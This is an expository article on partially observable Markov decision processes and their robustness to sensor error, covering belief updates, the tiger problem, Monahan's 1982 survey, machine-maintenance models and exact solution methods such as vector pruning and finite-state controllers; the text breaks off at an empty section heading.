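# Partially observable Markov decision processes and robustness to sensor error

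## What does a partially observable Markov decision process add to an ordinary one?

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that must choose a series of actions without seeing the true state of its environment. The agent receives only readings, which depend on the state but may be wrong or ambiguous. For example, a robot may be unsure which corridor it is in, and a factory manager may have to judge from a machine's output whether it has worn out. The model grew out of control theory and operations research in the 1960s, and its uses now range from robot navigation to the protection of rare animals.

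The model also provides a benchmark for studying sensor error. An agent with a noisy sensor will usually do worse than one that sees everything, however well it reasons. The POMDP's optimal policy is the best possible with that sensor, so it determines how much of the loss is unavoidable. Any further loss in a real system comes from its own policy or from a mistaken model of its sensor, and a better design could in principle avoid it.

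### The ordinary process

An ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) has a set of states, a set of actions and two functions. The transition function T(s' | s, a) gives the probability that the system moves to state s' when the agent takes action a in state s. The reward function R(s, a) gives the expected immediate payoff. The process is called "Markov" because both functions depend only on the current state and action, not on how the system reached that state.

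Williams and Brown (2022), in *Partial observability and management of ecological systems*, illustrate this with waterfowl hunting in North America, where regulators set new rules every year. The state is the number of birds, the action is the harvest rate the year's rules aim for, and the reward is the harvest. The transition function covers everything that changes the population from one year to the next, including the weather and hunting. In the MDP version, the regulators know the number of birds exactly.

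A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and in an MDP it can be as simple as a table with one action per state. Its value is the total reward the agent can expect from following it. Because the process may never end, researchers usually multiply a reward t steps away by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so that the sum stays finite. With γ = 0.95, a reward 14 steps away counts for about half. The expected discounted sum also equals the expected undiscounted reward if the process has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each step.

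The value of a policy π obeys a recursive equation:

V_π(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ_s' T(s' | s, π(s)) V_π(s')

That is, the value of a state is the reward now plus the discounted average value of the states that may come next. There is one such equation for each state, and together they have a single solution. For the best policy, the action that makes the right-hand side largest replaces π(s). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998), the standard account of POMDPs for artificial intelligence researchers, cites Ronald Howard's 1960 result that, with discounting over an unlimited future, some policy that depends only on the current state is best from every starting state. An agent in an MDP therefore does not need memory.

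All this assumes that T and R are known. When they are not, the agent can use reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its policy accordingly. ACM (2025) made this distinction when it gave Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton the Turing Award for founding the field, and explained that standard MDP theory assumes the agent knows everything about the process, while reinforcement learning allows the environment and the rewards to be unknown. Reinforcement learning combined with neural networks produced the Go program AlphaGo, and one form of it is used in the second phase of ChatGPT's training. The goal is still a policy with a high value, and the simplest versions still treat the agent's input as if it were the state.

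### The observation function

A POMDP keeps all the parts of the MDP and adds a set of possible observations and an observation function Z(o | a, s'), the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s'. The agent sees o instead of s'. In the waterfowl example, the regulators now have survey data instead of the true number of birds.

With few states and readings, Z is a small table for each action. Monahan (1982), in *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, calls this table the information matrix and uses the example of a machine in either good or bad condition. The table below shows three sensors for such a machine, with illustrative figures for the middle one.

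| True condition | Perfect sensor reads "good" | Perfect sensor reads "bad" | Noisy sensor reads "good" | Noisy sensor reads "bad" | Useless sensor reads "good" | Useless sensor reads "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bad | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The identity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, represents a perfect sensor. Each reading then belongs to exactly one state, so the POMDP is an ordinary MDP. A useless sensor has a matrix with identical rows, so each reading is as likely in one condition as in the other. Monahan's example of an uninformative sensor is a matrix with a column of 1s, the special case of a gauge stuck at one value.

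A sensor is informative to the extent that the rows of its table differ, even if its readings are wrong. A gauge that always showed "bad" for a good machine and "good" for a bad one would be as useful as a perfect gauge to anyone who knew its table. The table also depends on the action. Inspecting a machine may give a much more informative reading than watching its output, so an agent can sometimes give up some reward to get better information.

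Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman point out in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* that if an agent treats its latest reading as the state, even the best policy of this kind can perform arbitrarily badly, because several states may look alike yet call for different actions. A robot in an office building, for example, would do the same thing at every junction that looks the same. Kaelbling and colleagues note that some randomness helps such a robot, since it may then happen on the right turn and is less likely to circle for ever, but the solution they propose is memory of past actions and readings.

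### The belief update

A full record of the past grows without limit, but the agent does not need to store it. It can keep a belief b, a probability distribution over the hidden states, and revise it after every step. Suppose that the agent holds belief b, takes action a and reads o. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each state s':

b'(s') = Pr(o | s', a, b) · Pr(s' | a, b) / Pr(o | a, b)

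Each piece on the right follows from the model. Once the action and the new state are given, the reading depends on nothing else, so the first factor is Z(o | a, s'). The second factor is the probability of arriving in s', whatever the reading. To find it, the agent adds up all the ways of getting there, weighting each old state by its belief: Σ_s T(s' | s, a) b(s). The denominator is the same for every s' and only makes the new probabilities sum to 1. Hence

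b'(s') ∝ Z(o | a, s') Σ_s T(s' | s, a) b(s)

where the sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The sum is a prediction of where the system has gone, and the factor Z corrects the prediction in the light of the reading. With a useless sensor Z is the same for all states, so it cancels and leaves the bare prediction. With a perfect one, Z is zero for every state but one and the belief becomes a certainty.

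Kaelbling and colleagues work this through for a row of four squares, the third of which is the goal. The agent can tell only whether it is at the goal. Moving east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent west, and a move into a wall leaves it in place. The agent is equally likely to start in any of the other three squares. It then moves east twice and each time observes that it is not at the goal.

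| Step | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 (goal) | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Prediction after first move east | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| Belief after reading "not the goal" | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
| Prediction after second move east | 0.055 | 0.090 | 0.450 | 0.405 |
| Belief after reading "not the goal" | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.736 |

The two readings are identical, and either one alone would leave three squares possible. Together with the memory of two moves east, they make it fairly likely that the agent is at the eastern wall, so the sensible next move is west.

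### Why the belief is enough

The Markov property lets the agent discard its history and keep only its belief, a probability for each possible state. Future states, rewards and readings depend on the past only through the present state, so the history is useful only as evidence about that state, and the belief already contains all of that evidence. The agent does not need the old records to update the belief either, since the update formula uses only the previous belief, the last action and the last reading. Two agents with different pasts but the same belief therefore have the same prospects and the same best action. Statisticians call a summary like the belief a sufficient statistic.

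It follows that the beliefs themselves form a Markov process, a result that Cassandra and colleagues credit to Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*. The hidden problem thus turns into an ordinary MDP, the belief MDP, whose states are beliefs. The agent always knows its own belief, so nothing in this new process is hidden. The actions are the same as before. From a belief b, action a leads to at most one new belief per possible reading, and the probability of each is Pr(o | a, b), the denominator that served above only to normalise. The reward for action a is the average of R(s, a) over the belief. The best value then satisfies an equation of the same form as in the ordinary case:

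V(b) = max_a [ Σ_s b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σ_o Pr(o | a, b) V(b') ]

where b' is the belief that follows from b, a and o. A policy that is best for the belief MDP is also best for the original POMDP.

The reward now depends on what the agent believes. Cassandra and colleagues argue that the agent still cannot increase its reward by believing that all is well, because Bayes' rule determines its beliefs. Their argument is sound, but it depends entirely on T and Z being correct. When they are, the belief gives the true probabilities of the states, so the reward averaged over the belief is the reward the agent will earn on average.

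The belief MDP also determines when it is worth gathering information. It does not separate actions that change the world from actions that gather information, because every action can do both. Kaelbling and colleagues observe that a robot that stops to ask for directions loses time, while one that drives on may crash and learn that it was in a dead end. The equation for V(b) includes both effects, the direct one through the reward and the informational one through the beliefs that may follow. A better belief has value only to the extent that it leads to better actions later.

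The best policy is much harder to compute in a POMDP than in an MDP, mainly because it must cover every possible belief about the state. With two states, an MDP policy covers only two cases, while a POMDP policy must cover every probability between 0 and 1 that the system is in the first state. With three states, the possible beliefs fill a triangle.

### The tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues give the standard small example in full. An agent stands before two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a large reward behind the other. It can open the left door, open the right door or listen. The reward is 10 for opening the safe door, −100 for opening the tiger's door and −1 for listening. Listening leaves the tiger where it is, and the agent hears a growl from the correct side with probability 0.85 and from the wrong side with probability 0.15. After the agent opens a door, the tiger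 moves to a random side and the game starts again. The observation that follows is equally likely to be a growl on the left or on the right, whatever the state, so it gives the agent no information about where the tiger is.

If the agent could see the tiger, this would be a trivial MDP in which it opens the other door and collects 10 every time. Without any information, the agent's belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.50, and opening either door is worth (10 − 100)/2 = −45 on average.

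Now the agent listens and hears a growl on the left. The tiger has not moved, so the prediction step changes nothing and only the correction matters:

b'(left) = 0.85 × 0.50 / (0.85 × 0.50 + 0.15 × 0.50) = 0.85

Opening the right door is now worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. The growl is right 85% of the time, and an agent that acts on it still loses on average, because one mistake wipes out the gains of ten correct choices. A second growl on the left gives

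b'(left) = 0.85 × 0.85 / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) = 0.7225 / 0.745 ≈ 0.97

and opening the right door is now worth about +6.7. If the second growl comes from the right instead, the two cancel and the belief returns to 0.50. In general each growl multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, in favour of the side from which it seems to come. The order of the growls is therefore irrelevant, and only the lead of one side over the other counts.

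| Lead of growls on one side | Belief that the tiger is on that side | Expected reward for opening the other door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.970 | +6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | +9.4 |

How sure the agent must be before opening a door depends on what else it could do. If it has one action left, listening is worth −1 and opening a door is worth 110p − 100, where p is its belief that the tiger is behind the other door. Opening is therefore better only when p is above 0.90. Kaelbling and colleagues accordingly find that listening is best on the last step for every belief from 0.10 to 0.90. The agent can no longer use the information by then, and listens only because that avoids the tiger at the smallest penalty.

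With two actions left, listening first is always at least as good as opening a door, even when the agent is nearly sure which door to open. Opening a door resets the belief to 0.50, and the best last action is then to listen, for a reward of −1. An agent that listens first receives the same −1 but then opens a door with better information. The two plans are equally good only when the agent's belief is above about 0.98, because a single contrary growl would then not change its choice of door.

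When the game goes on indefinitely and later rewards count for less, an agent that starts with no information should listen until it has heard the tiger twice more on one side than on the other, and then open the opposite door. A third growl on the same side would raise the expected reward from opening the door to 9.4, but listening again loses another 1 in reward and delays the payoff, and the next growl may well come from the other side. The agent only has to remember the current lead, but it can't follow this policy using the latest growl alone, because after a growl on the left it should open the right door if the left was already ahead by one and keep listening if the lead was zero.

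### What the model takes for granted

Every figure in the tiger problem depends on the 0.85 accuracy, which the agent had from the start and did not learn from the growls. Monahan states that in a POMDP the decision maker knows every element of the process and gathers information only about the current state. He distinguishes this model from a separate literature on Bayesian control, in which the transition probabilities, for instance, may be unknown. The belief protects an agent against an unreliable sensor only if the agent knows how unreliable the sensor is. If the assumed reliability is wrong, the update formula produces the wrong probabilities.

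The standard model also keeps Z the same at every step, but real sensors age. Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, give calibration drift and sensor degradation as typical reasons a system in use departs from the model its designers assumed, and cite a NASA lunar rover as an example of a machine for which this matters.

Finally, Z may make the chance of a false reading depend on the state and the action just taken, but not on the agent's policy. A thermometer meets this condition because its errors do not depend on what anyone plans to do about the temperature, but an opponent who tampers with the thermometer may violate it. If the opponent follows a fixed rule, even a random one, the problem is still a POMDP with that rule as its observation function. *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024)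 takes this known result as a starting point. If the opponent picks whichever false reading does most harm to the policy in use, the readings do not have the fixed probabilities that Z requires. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, argue for this reason that the POMDP cannot describe worst-case errors.

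These conditions can fail separately, and each question about robustness relaxes one of them. The assumed Z may be wrong, it may drift after the designer has chosen a policy, or an adversary may choose the errors knowing that policy.

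## What did Monahan's 1982 survey establish?

George Monahan's survey, published in *Management Science* in January 1982, collected problems from statistics, control engineering and management and showed that they all fit the POMDP model, though many had not been described that way. It also reviewed the methods for computing policies, most of which came from Edward Sondik. Its main lesson about sensor error is that unreliable readings can turn a simple best policy into a complicated one, as well as lower the agent's reward.

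Monahan introduces the model by extending Ronald Howard's comparison of an MDP to a frog jumping between lily pads. In Monahan's version, fog covers the pond, so the frog is uncertain which pad it is on but can gather information before it jumps. An agent in this position may be wrong about where it started, and it may also misread the evidence about where it is now. Monahan considers misreading the more serious source of error.

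### Where the model came from

Monahan treats Abraham Wald's work of the 1940s on sequential sampling as an early special case of a partially observable Markov decision process. An inspector tests items one at a time and decides after each test whether to judge the batch or pay for another test. The quality of the batch is a hidden state that never changes. In the 1950s David Blackwell studied the entropy, or unpredictability, of a Markov chain that an observer sees only in part.

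Monahan credits Drake (1962) with the first explicit POMDP, in *Observation of a Markov process through a noisy channel*, an MIT doctoral thesis that Howard supervised. The term "noisy channel" comes from communications engineering, where a channel may corrupt the message it carries, and Monahan still calls the possible readings "messages". Sawaki and Ichikawa (1978) instead name Eugene Dynkin as the person who introduced the partially observable process. Monahan also lists Dynkin and Albert Shiryaev (spelled "Sirjaev") as the first to study the control of random processes with incomplete information.

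In 1965 Charlotte Striebel proved, for a wide class of control problems, that the belief contains all the information a decision maker needs. Åström and Masanao Aoki formulated POMDPs with a finite number of steps at about the same time. By Monahan's account, Sondik's 1971 thesis was the first to overcome the difficulty of computing an optimal policy. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (Smallwood and Sondik, 1973) illustrates the method with a machine that needs maintenance, also Monahan's main example.

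### The two-state machine

The machine is either good or bad, and its operator cannot see which. In each period the operator can do nothing, inspect the machine or repair it. A good machine turns bad with probability d per period, and a bad machine stays bad until the operator repairs it.

| Action | Effect on the machine | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | A good machine turns bad with probability d | The output looks good with probability α₁ if the machine is good and α₂ if it is bad |
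| Inspect | The same as doing nothing | The inspector is right with probability ν₁ if the machine is good and ν₂ if it is bad |
| Repair | The machine is good with probability 1 − d, whatever its earlier condition | Not needed, because the repair resets the belief |

Most earlier models follow from fixing these four probabilities. With α₁ = α₂ = 1, the output always looks good, so running the machine gives no information. With ν₁ = ν₂ = 1, inspection reveals the true condition.

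According to Monahan, Girshick and Rubin made both of these assumptions in their 1952 model of quality control, the first model of this kind. But Ross (1968), in *Quality Control Under Markovian Deterioration*, says that an inspection in their model gives evidence about the machine's condition but may not determine it with certainty. Monahan and Ross agree that Girshick and Rubin were wrong about the best policy, which they said was to run the machine while the probability of a fault is low, inspect it when the probability is moderate and repair it when the probability is high. Howard Taylor found a counterexample in the 1960s.

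### Ross's four regions

Girshick and Rubin's mistake was natural, because results of this kind are common in ordinary MDPs. For example, if the operator can see how worn a machine is, and more worn machines tend to deteriorate further, the best policy is to replace the machine once its wear passes a fixed level. Operations researchers call this a control-limit policy, and it is easy to follow and requires finding only one number.

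Ross worked out what happens when running the machine gives no information and inspection gives perfect information. Let P be the operator's belief that the machine is bad. Running a bad machine costs C per period, and running a good one costs nothing. An inspection costs I and a repair costs R, where C < I < R. The operator does not see the cost C when it arises, since that would reveal the machine's condition. If V(P) is the lowest expected total cost from belief P, and γ is the discount factor, the three actions cost

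- run: CP + γV(d + (1 − d)P)
- inspect: I + γ[P·V(1) + (1 − P)·V(d)]
- repair: R + γV(d)

and V(P) is the smallest of the three. Ross first shows that V is concave, meaning that its graph never dips below a straight line drawn between two of its points. The cost of inspecting is itself a straight line in P. If inspecting is best at two beliefs, this line touches V at both. Between them V cannot fall below the line, because V is concave, and it cannot rise above it, because V is the smallest of the three costs. Inspecting is therefore best everywhere in between, and the beliefs at which the operator should inspect form a single interval.

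The same reasoning shows that repair is also best on an interval. Since V never falls as P rises, this interval extends to certainty that the machine is bad. Running is best when P is near zero and in any gap between the inspection and repair intervals. There are thus at most four regions: run, inspect, run again and repair.

Ross showed that the second running region can occur, although it seems wrong to stop inspecting just as the machine becomes more suspect. The example uses C = 4, I = 6, R = 10 and d = 0.1. With eight periods left and no discounting, the operator should run the machine below a belief of 0.404, inspect from there to 0.489, run it again up to 0.521 and repair it above that. The table gives the expected total costs under Ross's cost functions.

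| Belief that the machine is bad | Run | Inspect | Repair | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 16.05 | 17.59 | 19.22 | Run |
| 0.45 | 18.93 | 18.78 | 19.22 | Inspect |
| 0.50 | 19.13 | 19.17 | 19.22 | Run |
| 0.60 | 19.53 | 19.96 | 19.22 | Repair |

At a belief of 0.50, running the machine postpones a repair by one period. The operator will repair it next period regardless, so inspecting now could only avoid an unnecessary repair, and the chance of that is now too small to justify the inspection's cost. Running is still slightly better than repairing at once, because a one-period delay saves about 2.09 in later costs, while running for that period costs 4P, or 2.00.

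Within the unexpected region, running the machine saves at most 0.07 compared with the better of the other two actions, about a third of one per cent of the total cost. The saving is small partly because two actions are equally good at the boundary between their regions. For the same reason, a small error in the belief near a boundary adds little to the cost. For example, an operator who believes that P is 0.50 when it should be 0.45 will run the machine instead of inspecting it, and pay 18.93 instead of 18.78.

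Ross also found that repair is never worthwhile when R is at least C / (1 − γ(1 − d)). This threshold is the discounted cost of bad output over the time a repaired machine would stay good on average. In the example, it approaches 40 as the discount factor approaches 1, far above the repair cost of 10.

### What imperfect readings do to the policy

Ross's proof depends on perfect inspection. Once the operator knows the machine's condition, the earlier belief no longer affects later decisions, so the cost of inspecting, plotted against that belief, is a straight line. If the inspector can be wrong, the belief after a report of "good" still depends on the belief before it. The line then becomes a curve, and the proof no longer rules out inspection being best in several separate intervals of belief.

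Monahan's own work supplies an example. A process is worth either 1 or 0 in each period, and a decision maker can stop once to collect its current value, continue to the next period, or pay to test the current value. *Optimal Stopping in a Partially Observable Markov Process with Costly Information* (Monahan, 1980) reported that when the test is imperfect, the best action can change five times as the believed probability that the value is 1 rises from 0 to 1: continue, test, continue, test, continue, stop. The paper linked this irregular policy to the way the value of information changes with what the decision maker already knows. When the test is perfect, the policy has Ross's form, with at most one testing region. *Optimal stopping in a partially observable binary-valued markov chain* (Monahan, 1982) used this regularity to compute the policy efficiently.

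In one attempt to extend Ross's result, *A Markov Quality Control Process Subject to Partial Observation*, White (1977) allowed noisy readings while the machine runs. The table follows Monahan's account of this work.

| Model | Readings while running | Inspection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross | None | Perfect | At most four regions |
| White, 1977 and 1978 | Noisy | Perfect | At most four regions |
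| Ehrenfeld, 1976 | None | Noisy | No conditions found that ensure a simple policy |
| White, 1979 | Noisy | Noisy | Control-limit policy under an additional condition |
| Wang, 1976 and 1977 | Various | Not available | Control-limit policy |

Monahan concludes that in most applications simple policies are best only when the decision maker can obtain perfect information about the state, and that their structure is "invariably lost" when readings are imperfect. Even the evidence in the survey shows that this is too strong. Under Chelsea White's 1979 conditions, a control-limit policy is still best with imperfect readings, although Monahan says that the new condition is difficult to interpret. Wang's results show the same when the operator can only run or replace the machine. In the tiger problem, the growls are unreliable, yet the best policy is simply to listen until the evidence is strong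 enough.

When readings are imperfect, the best policy is not guaranteed in general to be simple, especially if the agent can pay for information. Albright's *Structural Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (1979) gives conditions under which the best action changes in only one direction as the belief rises, for problems with two states and actions that mainly improve the system instead of inspecting it. It also describes the difficulties that arise with three or more states. *A Two-State Partially Observable Markov Decision Process with Uniformly Distributed Observations* (1996) proves that a control limit is best for a good-or-bad machine whose condition the operator must infer from its output, when the only choices are to continue or replace.

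Monahan doubted that the loss of structure would matter much in practice. He suggested that a simple policy could be "good enough" given the effort of computing the best one, and left the question to further research. Ross's figures support this for one small problem, but they cannot show how much a simple rule would lose when there are many states and the inspections are noisy.

Researchers have continued to prove such results for particular kinds of problem. One approach covers machines that give no readings while running, so the belief depends only on the last condition the operator saw and the time since. Klein used a related idea in 1962, with decisions of the form "repair now, but do not inspect in the next m periods". Rosenfield (1976), in *Markovian Deterioration with Uncertain Information*, treated a machine with many levels of wear and again found at most four regions. Avrachenkov,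 Piunovskiy and Zhang (2026), in *Threshold Structure of Optimal Policies in Restart POMDPs*, study a controller that either leaves a hidden process alone or restarts it and sees its new state. They prove that if costs grow as the process runs, the best policy is to restart it after a fixed time that depends on the last state seen. If the states can also be ordered from better to worse, and worse states tend to lead to worse ones, the waiting time never increases as the last state seen gets worse.

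*Maintenance optimization of a two-component system with mixed observability* (2026) studies a machine with two components, where the operator can see the condition of only one. It proves that as the visible component deteriorates, the operator needs less evidence that the hidden one is in poor condition before servicing both is better than doing nothing.

### Applications outside the factory

Monahan showed that the same model fits problems that have nothing to do with machines. The table gives some of his examples.

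| Problem | Hidden state | Actions | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost control (Kaplan, 1969) | Whether a department's costs are out of control | Do nothing or correct them | Reported costs |
| Internal audit (Hughes, 1977) | How well a firm's internal controls work | Do nothing, audit or restore the controls | Audit findings |
| Teaching (Karush and Dear, 1967) | Which items a learner has mastered | Choose the next item | The learner's answers |
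| Search (Pollock, 1970) | Which of two regions a moving object is in | Choose a region to examine | Whether the object turns up |
| Shared computer channel (Platzman, 1977) | What the other terminals are doing | Transmit or wait | Outcomes of attempts to transmit |
| Questionnaires (White, 1976) | What kind of person is answering | Choose a question | Answers that may be untrue |

Some of these problems have simple solutions. Kaplan's cost problem has a control-limit policy. In the teaching problem, the best choice at each step is the item the learner is least likely to have mastered. Monahan's formula gives this rule, but the sentence explaining it has "highest" instead of "lowest". The search problem is like the machine models in that Pollock could prove that the best policy had a special structure only under forms of perfect observation.

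In the health-care model that Smallwood, Sondik and Offensend published in 1971, the hidden state is the patient's condition, and the readings are symptoms and test results. The model also has "physician states", which are beliefs, each a physician's probability distribution over the patient's possible conditions. Two physicians treating the same patient can therefore be in different physician states.

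The questionnaire shows that sensor error can include deliberate lies. The model treats a false answer like a faulty gauge reading, as long as each kind of person gives each answer with a fixed probability.

### The assumption of a known model

All these applications rely on Monahan's assumption that only the current state is uncertain, so an auditor must know how often an audit misses a weakness, and a teacher must know how often a learner guesses correctly.

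Ross had already considered what to do when the assumption fails. Ross wrote that the operator will probably know the costs, but quite likely not the rate of deterioration d. The operator can estimate d from past records of how long the machine ran between when it was last known to be good and the next inspection, and whether that inspection found it still good. If every interval is n periods long and a fraction f of the inspections find the machine good, the most likely value of d is 1 − f^(1/n). For example, if 59% of inspections find the machine still good after five periods, the estimate is about 0.10.

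This estimate also depends on perfect inspection. If inspectors sometimes reported a fault in a good machine, the same records could result from a high rate of deterioration or a high rate of false alarms, and the operator would need other evidence to tell them apart. Ross also gave a method for an operator who starts with a probability distribution over d. The operator updates this distribution together with the belief about the machine, which makes the problem much larger.

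Nine years after Monahan's survey, *A Survey of Solution Techniques for the Partially Observed Markov Decision Process* (White, 1991) named two limits on the use of POMDPs. They need a lot of data, and realistic problems can take a lot of computation. To deal with the lack of data, White suggested extending to POMDPs the methods that already existed for MDPs whose parameters are known only to lie within certain sets. White's survey deals almost entirely with computation.

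Lovejoy (1991), in *A survey of algorithmic methods for partially observed Markov decision processes*, likewise says that the model's potential for applications is "largely unrealized" because exact methods are intractable for even modest-sized problems.

Artificial intelligence researchers took up the model soon afterwards. Many of their planning systems had represented an agent's knowledge in formal logic and assumed that the outcome of every action is certain. In 1994 Cassandra and colleagues, citing Monahan and Lovejoy for the model, presented the POMDP as a better basis for planning, along with a faster algorithm. They kept Monahan's assumption, since their method finds good policies "given a complete model of the environment". A few years later, in *A Survey of POMDP Applications*, Cassandra reported that most recent interest in the model came from artificial intelligence. He added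 uses such as elevator control, fisheries and the search for submarines, but judged that POMDP methods were still far from what a successful autonomous robot would need.

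## How is the best policy under noisy observation computed, and how hard is it?

A POMDP policy must cover infinitely many beliefs, but Edward Sondik found that when a limited number of steps remain, a finite list of vectors gives the exact value of every belief. The list can grow very fast, so most later methods try to keep it short or avoid building it.

### Plans as vectors

A conditional plan says what to do now and what to do after each possible reading until the steps run out. In the tiger problem, one plan for two steps is to listen, then open the right door after a growl on the left or listen again after a growl on the right. If the tiger is on the left, this plan is worth

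−1 + 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × (−1) = 7.35

on average, without discounting. If the tiger is on the right, the same sum gives −1 + 0.15 × (−100) + 0.85 × (−1) = −16.85. The vector (7.35, −16.85) holds everything the agent needs to know about the plan's rewards. If it believes with probability p that the tiger is on the left, the plan is worth 7.35p − 16.85(1 − p), which is a straight line when plotted against p.

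Every plan has such a line, and the best value at each belief is the height of the highest line there. The value function is therefore the upper edge of these lines, or of flat surfaces when there are more than two states. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* established this property, called piecewise linear and convex. The table shows the five plans that make up the edge for the two-step tiger problem, all of which start by listening.

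| After a growl on the left | After a growl on the right | Value if tiger is on the left | Value if tiger is on the right | Best when the belief in "left" is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open left | Open left | −101 | 9 | Below 0.02 |
| Listen | Open left | −16.85 | 7.35 | 0.02 to 0.39 |
| Listen | Listen | −2 | −2 | 0.39 to 0.61 |
| Open right | Listen | 7.35 | −16.85 | 0.61 to 0.98 |
| Open right | Open right | 9 | −101 | Above 0.98 |

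The convex shape reflects the value of information. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two beliefs is the right one. An agent that sees the coin can choose the best plan for each belief, but one that doesn't must use the same plan for both. The value of the average belief therefore can't exceed the average of the two beliefs' values. Ross's value function for the machine was concave because it measured cost instead of reward.

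### Adding a step and pruning the list

To plan one step further ahead, an algorithm combines each action with the plans it already has. It picks an action a and, for each reading o, an old vector α_o to follow if that reading comes. The new vector is

α(s) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s' T(s' | s, a) Σ_o Z(o | a, s') α_o(s')

The result is still linear in the belief because the equation for V(b) multiplies by Pr(o | a, b), which cancels the division by the same number in the belief update.

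Each step creates one new vector for each action and each way of assigning old vectors to readings, so the new count is the number of actions times the old count raised to the power of the number of readings. The tiger problem has three actions and two readings. Starting from a single vector of zeros, the counts are 3, 27, 2,187 and 14,348,907 after one, two, three and four steps. Because the number of readings is in the exponent, a sensor that makes finer distinctions can make the exact calculation much harder, even though it helps the agent. With 5 actions and 30 readings, a list of two vectors would produce more than five billion.

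Only five of the 27 two-step vectors are needed. Listening and then opening the door opposite the growl, for example, is worth −7.5 in both states, so it is always worse than listening twice. An algorithm that discards the 22 unneeded vectors has 75 candidates at the next step instead of 2,187.

Comparing vectors in pairs is not enough to find all the useless ones, since one rival may beat a vector at low beliefs and another at high beliefs. Monahan gives a linear program that settles the matter. A linear program finds the smallest or largest value of a linear formula subject to linear constraints. This one searches for the belief b at which the vector α comes closest to the upper edge:

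minimise x − b·α, subject to x ≥ b·α' for every vector α' in the list

Here b·α is the plan's value at belief b, and x is the height of the edge there. If the smallest gap between them is zero, the vector touches the edge and the algorithm keeps it. Otherwise, the algorithm removes it.

Comparing each candidate vector with all the others takes one linear program per candidate, with as many constraints as there are candidates. James Lark's improvement, described by White, compares each candidate only with the vectors already known to be useful. Two other methods avoid listing all the candidates. Sondik's "one-pass" algorithm computes the best vector at some belief, finds the region where the same choices remain best, and moves on to the neighbouring regions. The Witness algorithm of Cassandra and colleagues uses a linear program to find a belief that the current list undervalues, adds the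 best vector for that belief, and repeats until it finds no more. Its running time is exponential only if the number of useful vectors is.

The Witness algorithm solved the largest problem tested, with 23 states, 4 actions and 11 observations, in under half an hour. However, that problem had a very simple solution. A few years later, Hansen's *An Improved Policy Iteration Algorithm for Partially Observable MDPs* put the practical limit of exact updates at about ten or fifteen states, actions or observations.

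When the process has no fixed end, the algorithm keeps adding steps until the value changes by less than a small ε at every belief. The value of the resulting policy is within 2εγ/(1 − γ) of the best, where γ is the discount factor. For γ = 0.95, this bound is 38ε.

### Finite-state controllers and short memories

Each useful vector has an action and, for each reading, a vector to follow next. If these links all lead to vectors in the same set, the vectors form a finite-state controller, a policy with a fixed number of memory nodes. The controller for the tiger problem has five nodes. The agent listens in three of them, which represent equal growl counts, a lead of one on the left and a lead of one on the right. In the other two, it opens a door and then returns to the node for equal counts.

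An agent that follows a controller does not need to update its belief or know any probabilities. The designer used the sensor's assumed accuracy to choose the nodes and links, so the controller does not change if the sensor later drifts. It is also easy to evaluate. If node n takes action a and moves to node n_o after reading o, its value in state s is

V(n, s) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s' T(s' | s, a) Σ_o Z(o | a, s') V(n_o, s')

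For the tiger controller this gives ten linear equations, one for each of its five nodes in each of two states.

Sondik used this in policy iteration, a method that evaluates a policy, improves it and repeats. But Sondik represented the policy as a division of the belief space into regions, each with one action. To evaluate the policy, the algorithm had to convert the regions into a controller, sometimes only approximately, and then convert the result back. Hansen reports that these conversions were so complicated that nobody used the method in practice, and that Sondik found an optimal policy with it for only one example, a two-state marketing problem.

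Hansen's improvement was to use the controller throughout. After each update, the algorithm compares the new vectors with those of the existing nodes. If a new vector is identical to an existing one, that node stays unchanged. If it is at least as good in every state, its action and links replace those of the existing node. Any other new vector becomes a new node. On ten test problems, the algorithm reached a given accuracy 10 to 120 times as fast as value iteration, which improves only the list of vectors. The controllers ranged from a few nodes to several hundred.

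Some problems have no optimal controller of finite size. Loren Platzman accepted a small loss and let the decision maker use only a fixed number of the latest readings and actions, an idea that Monahan traces to Drake. Finding the best such policy is a nonlinear optimisation problem, and a search may stop at a solution that is only locally best, so Platzman also bounded how far the result could be from the optimum.

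White and Scherer developed the idea into a method for bounding the optimal value. It takes the last M readings and actions as known and considers every possible state before them. The most favourable assumption about that state gives an upper bound, and the least favourable gives a lower bound. A larger M narrows the gap, but the work grows in proportion to (number of actions × number of readings)^(M+1). The bounds coincide if the last M readings and actions make the earlier belief irrelevant. How soon that happens depends on the problem, particularly the sensor.

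### What the hardness proofs say

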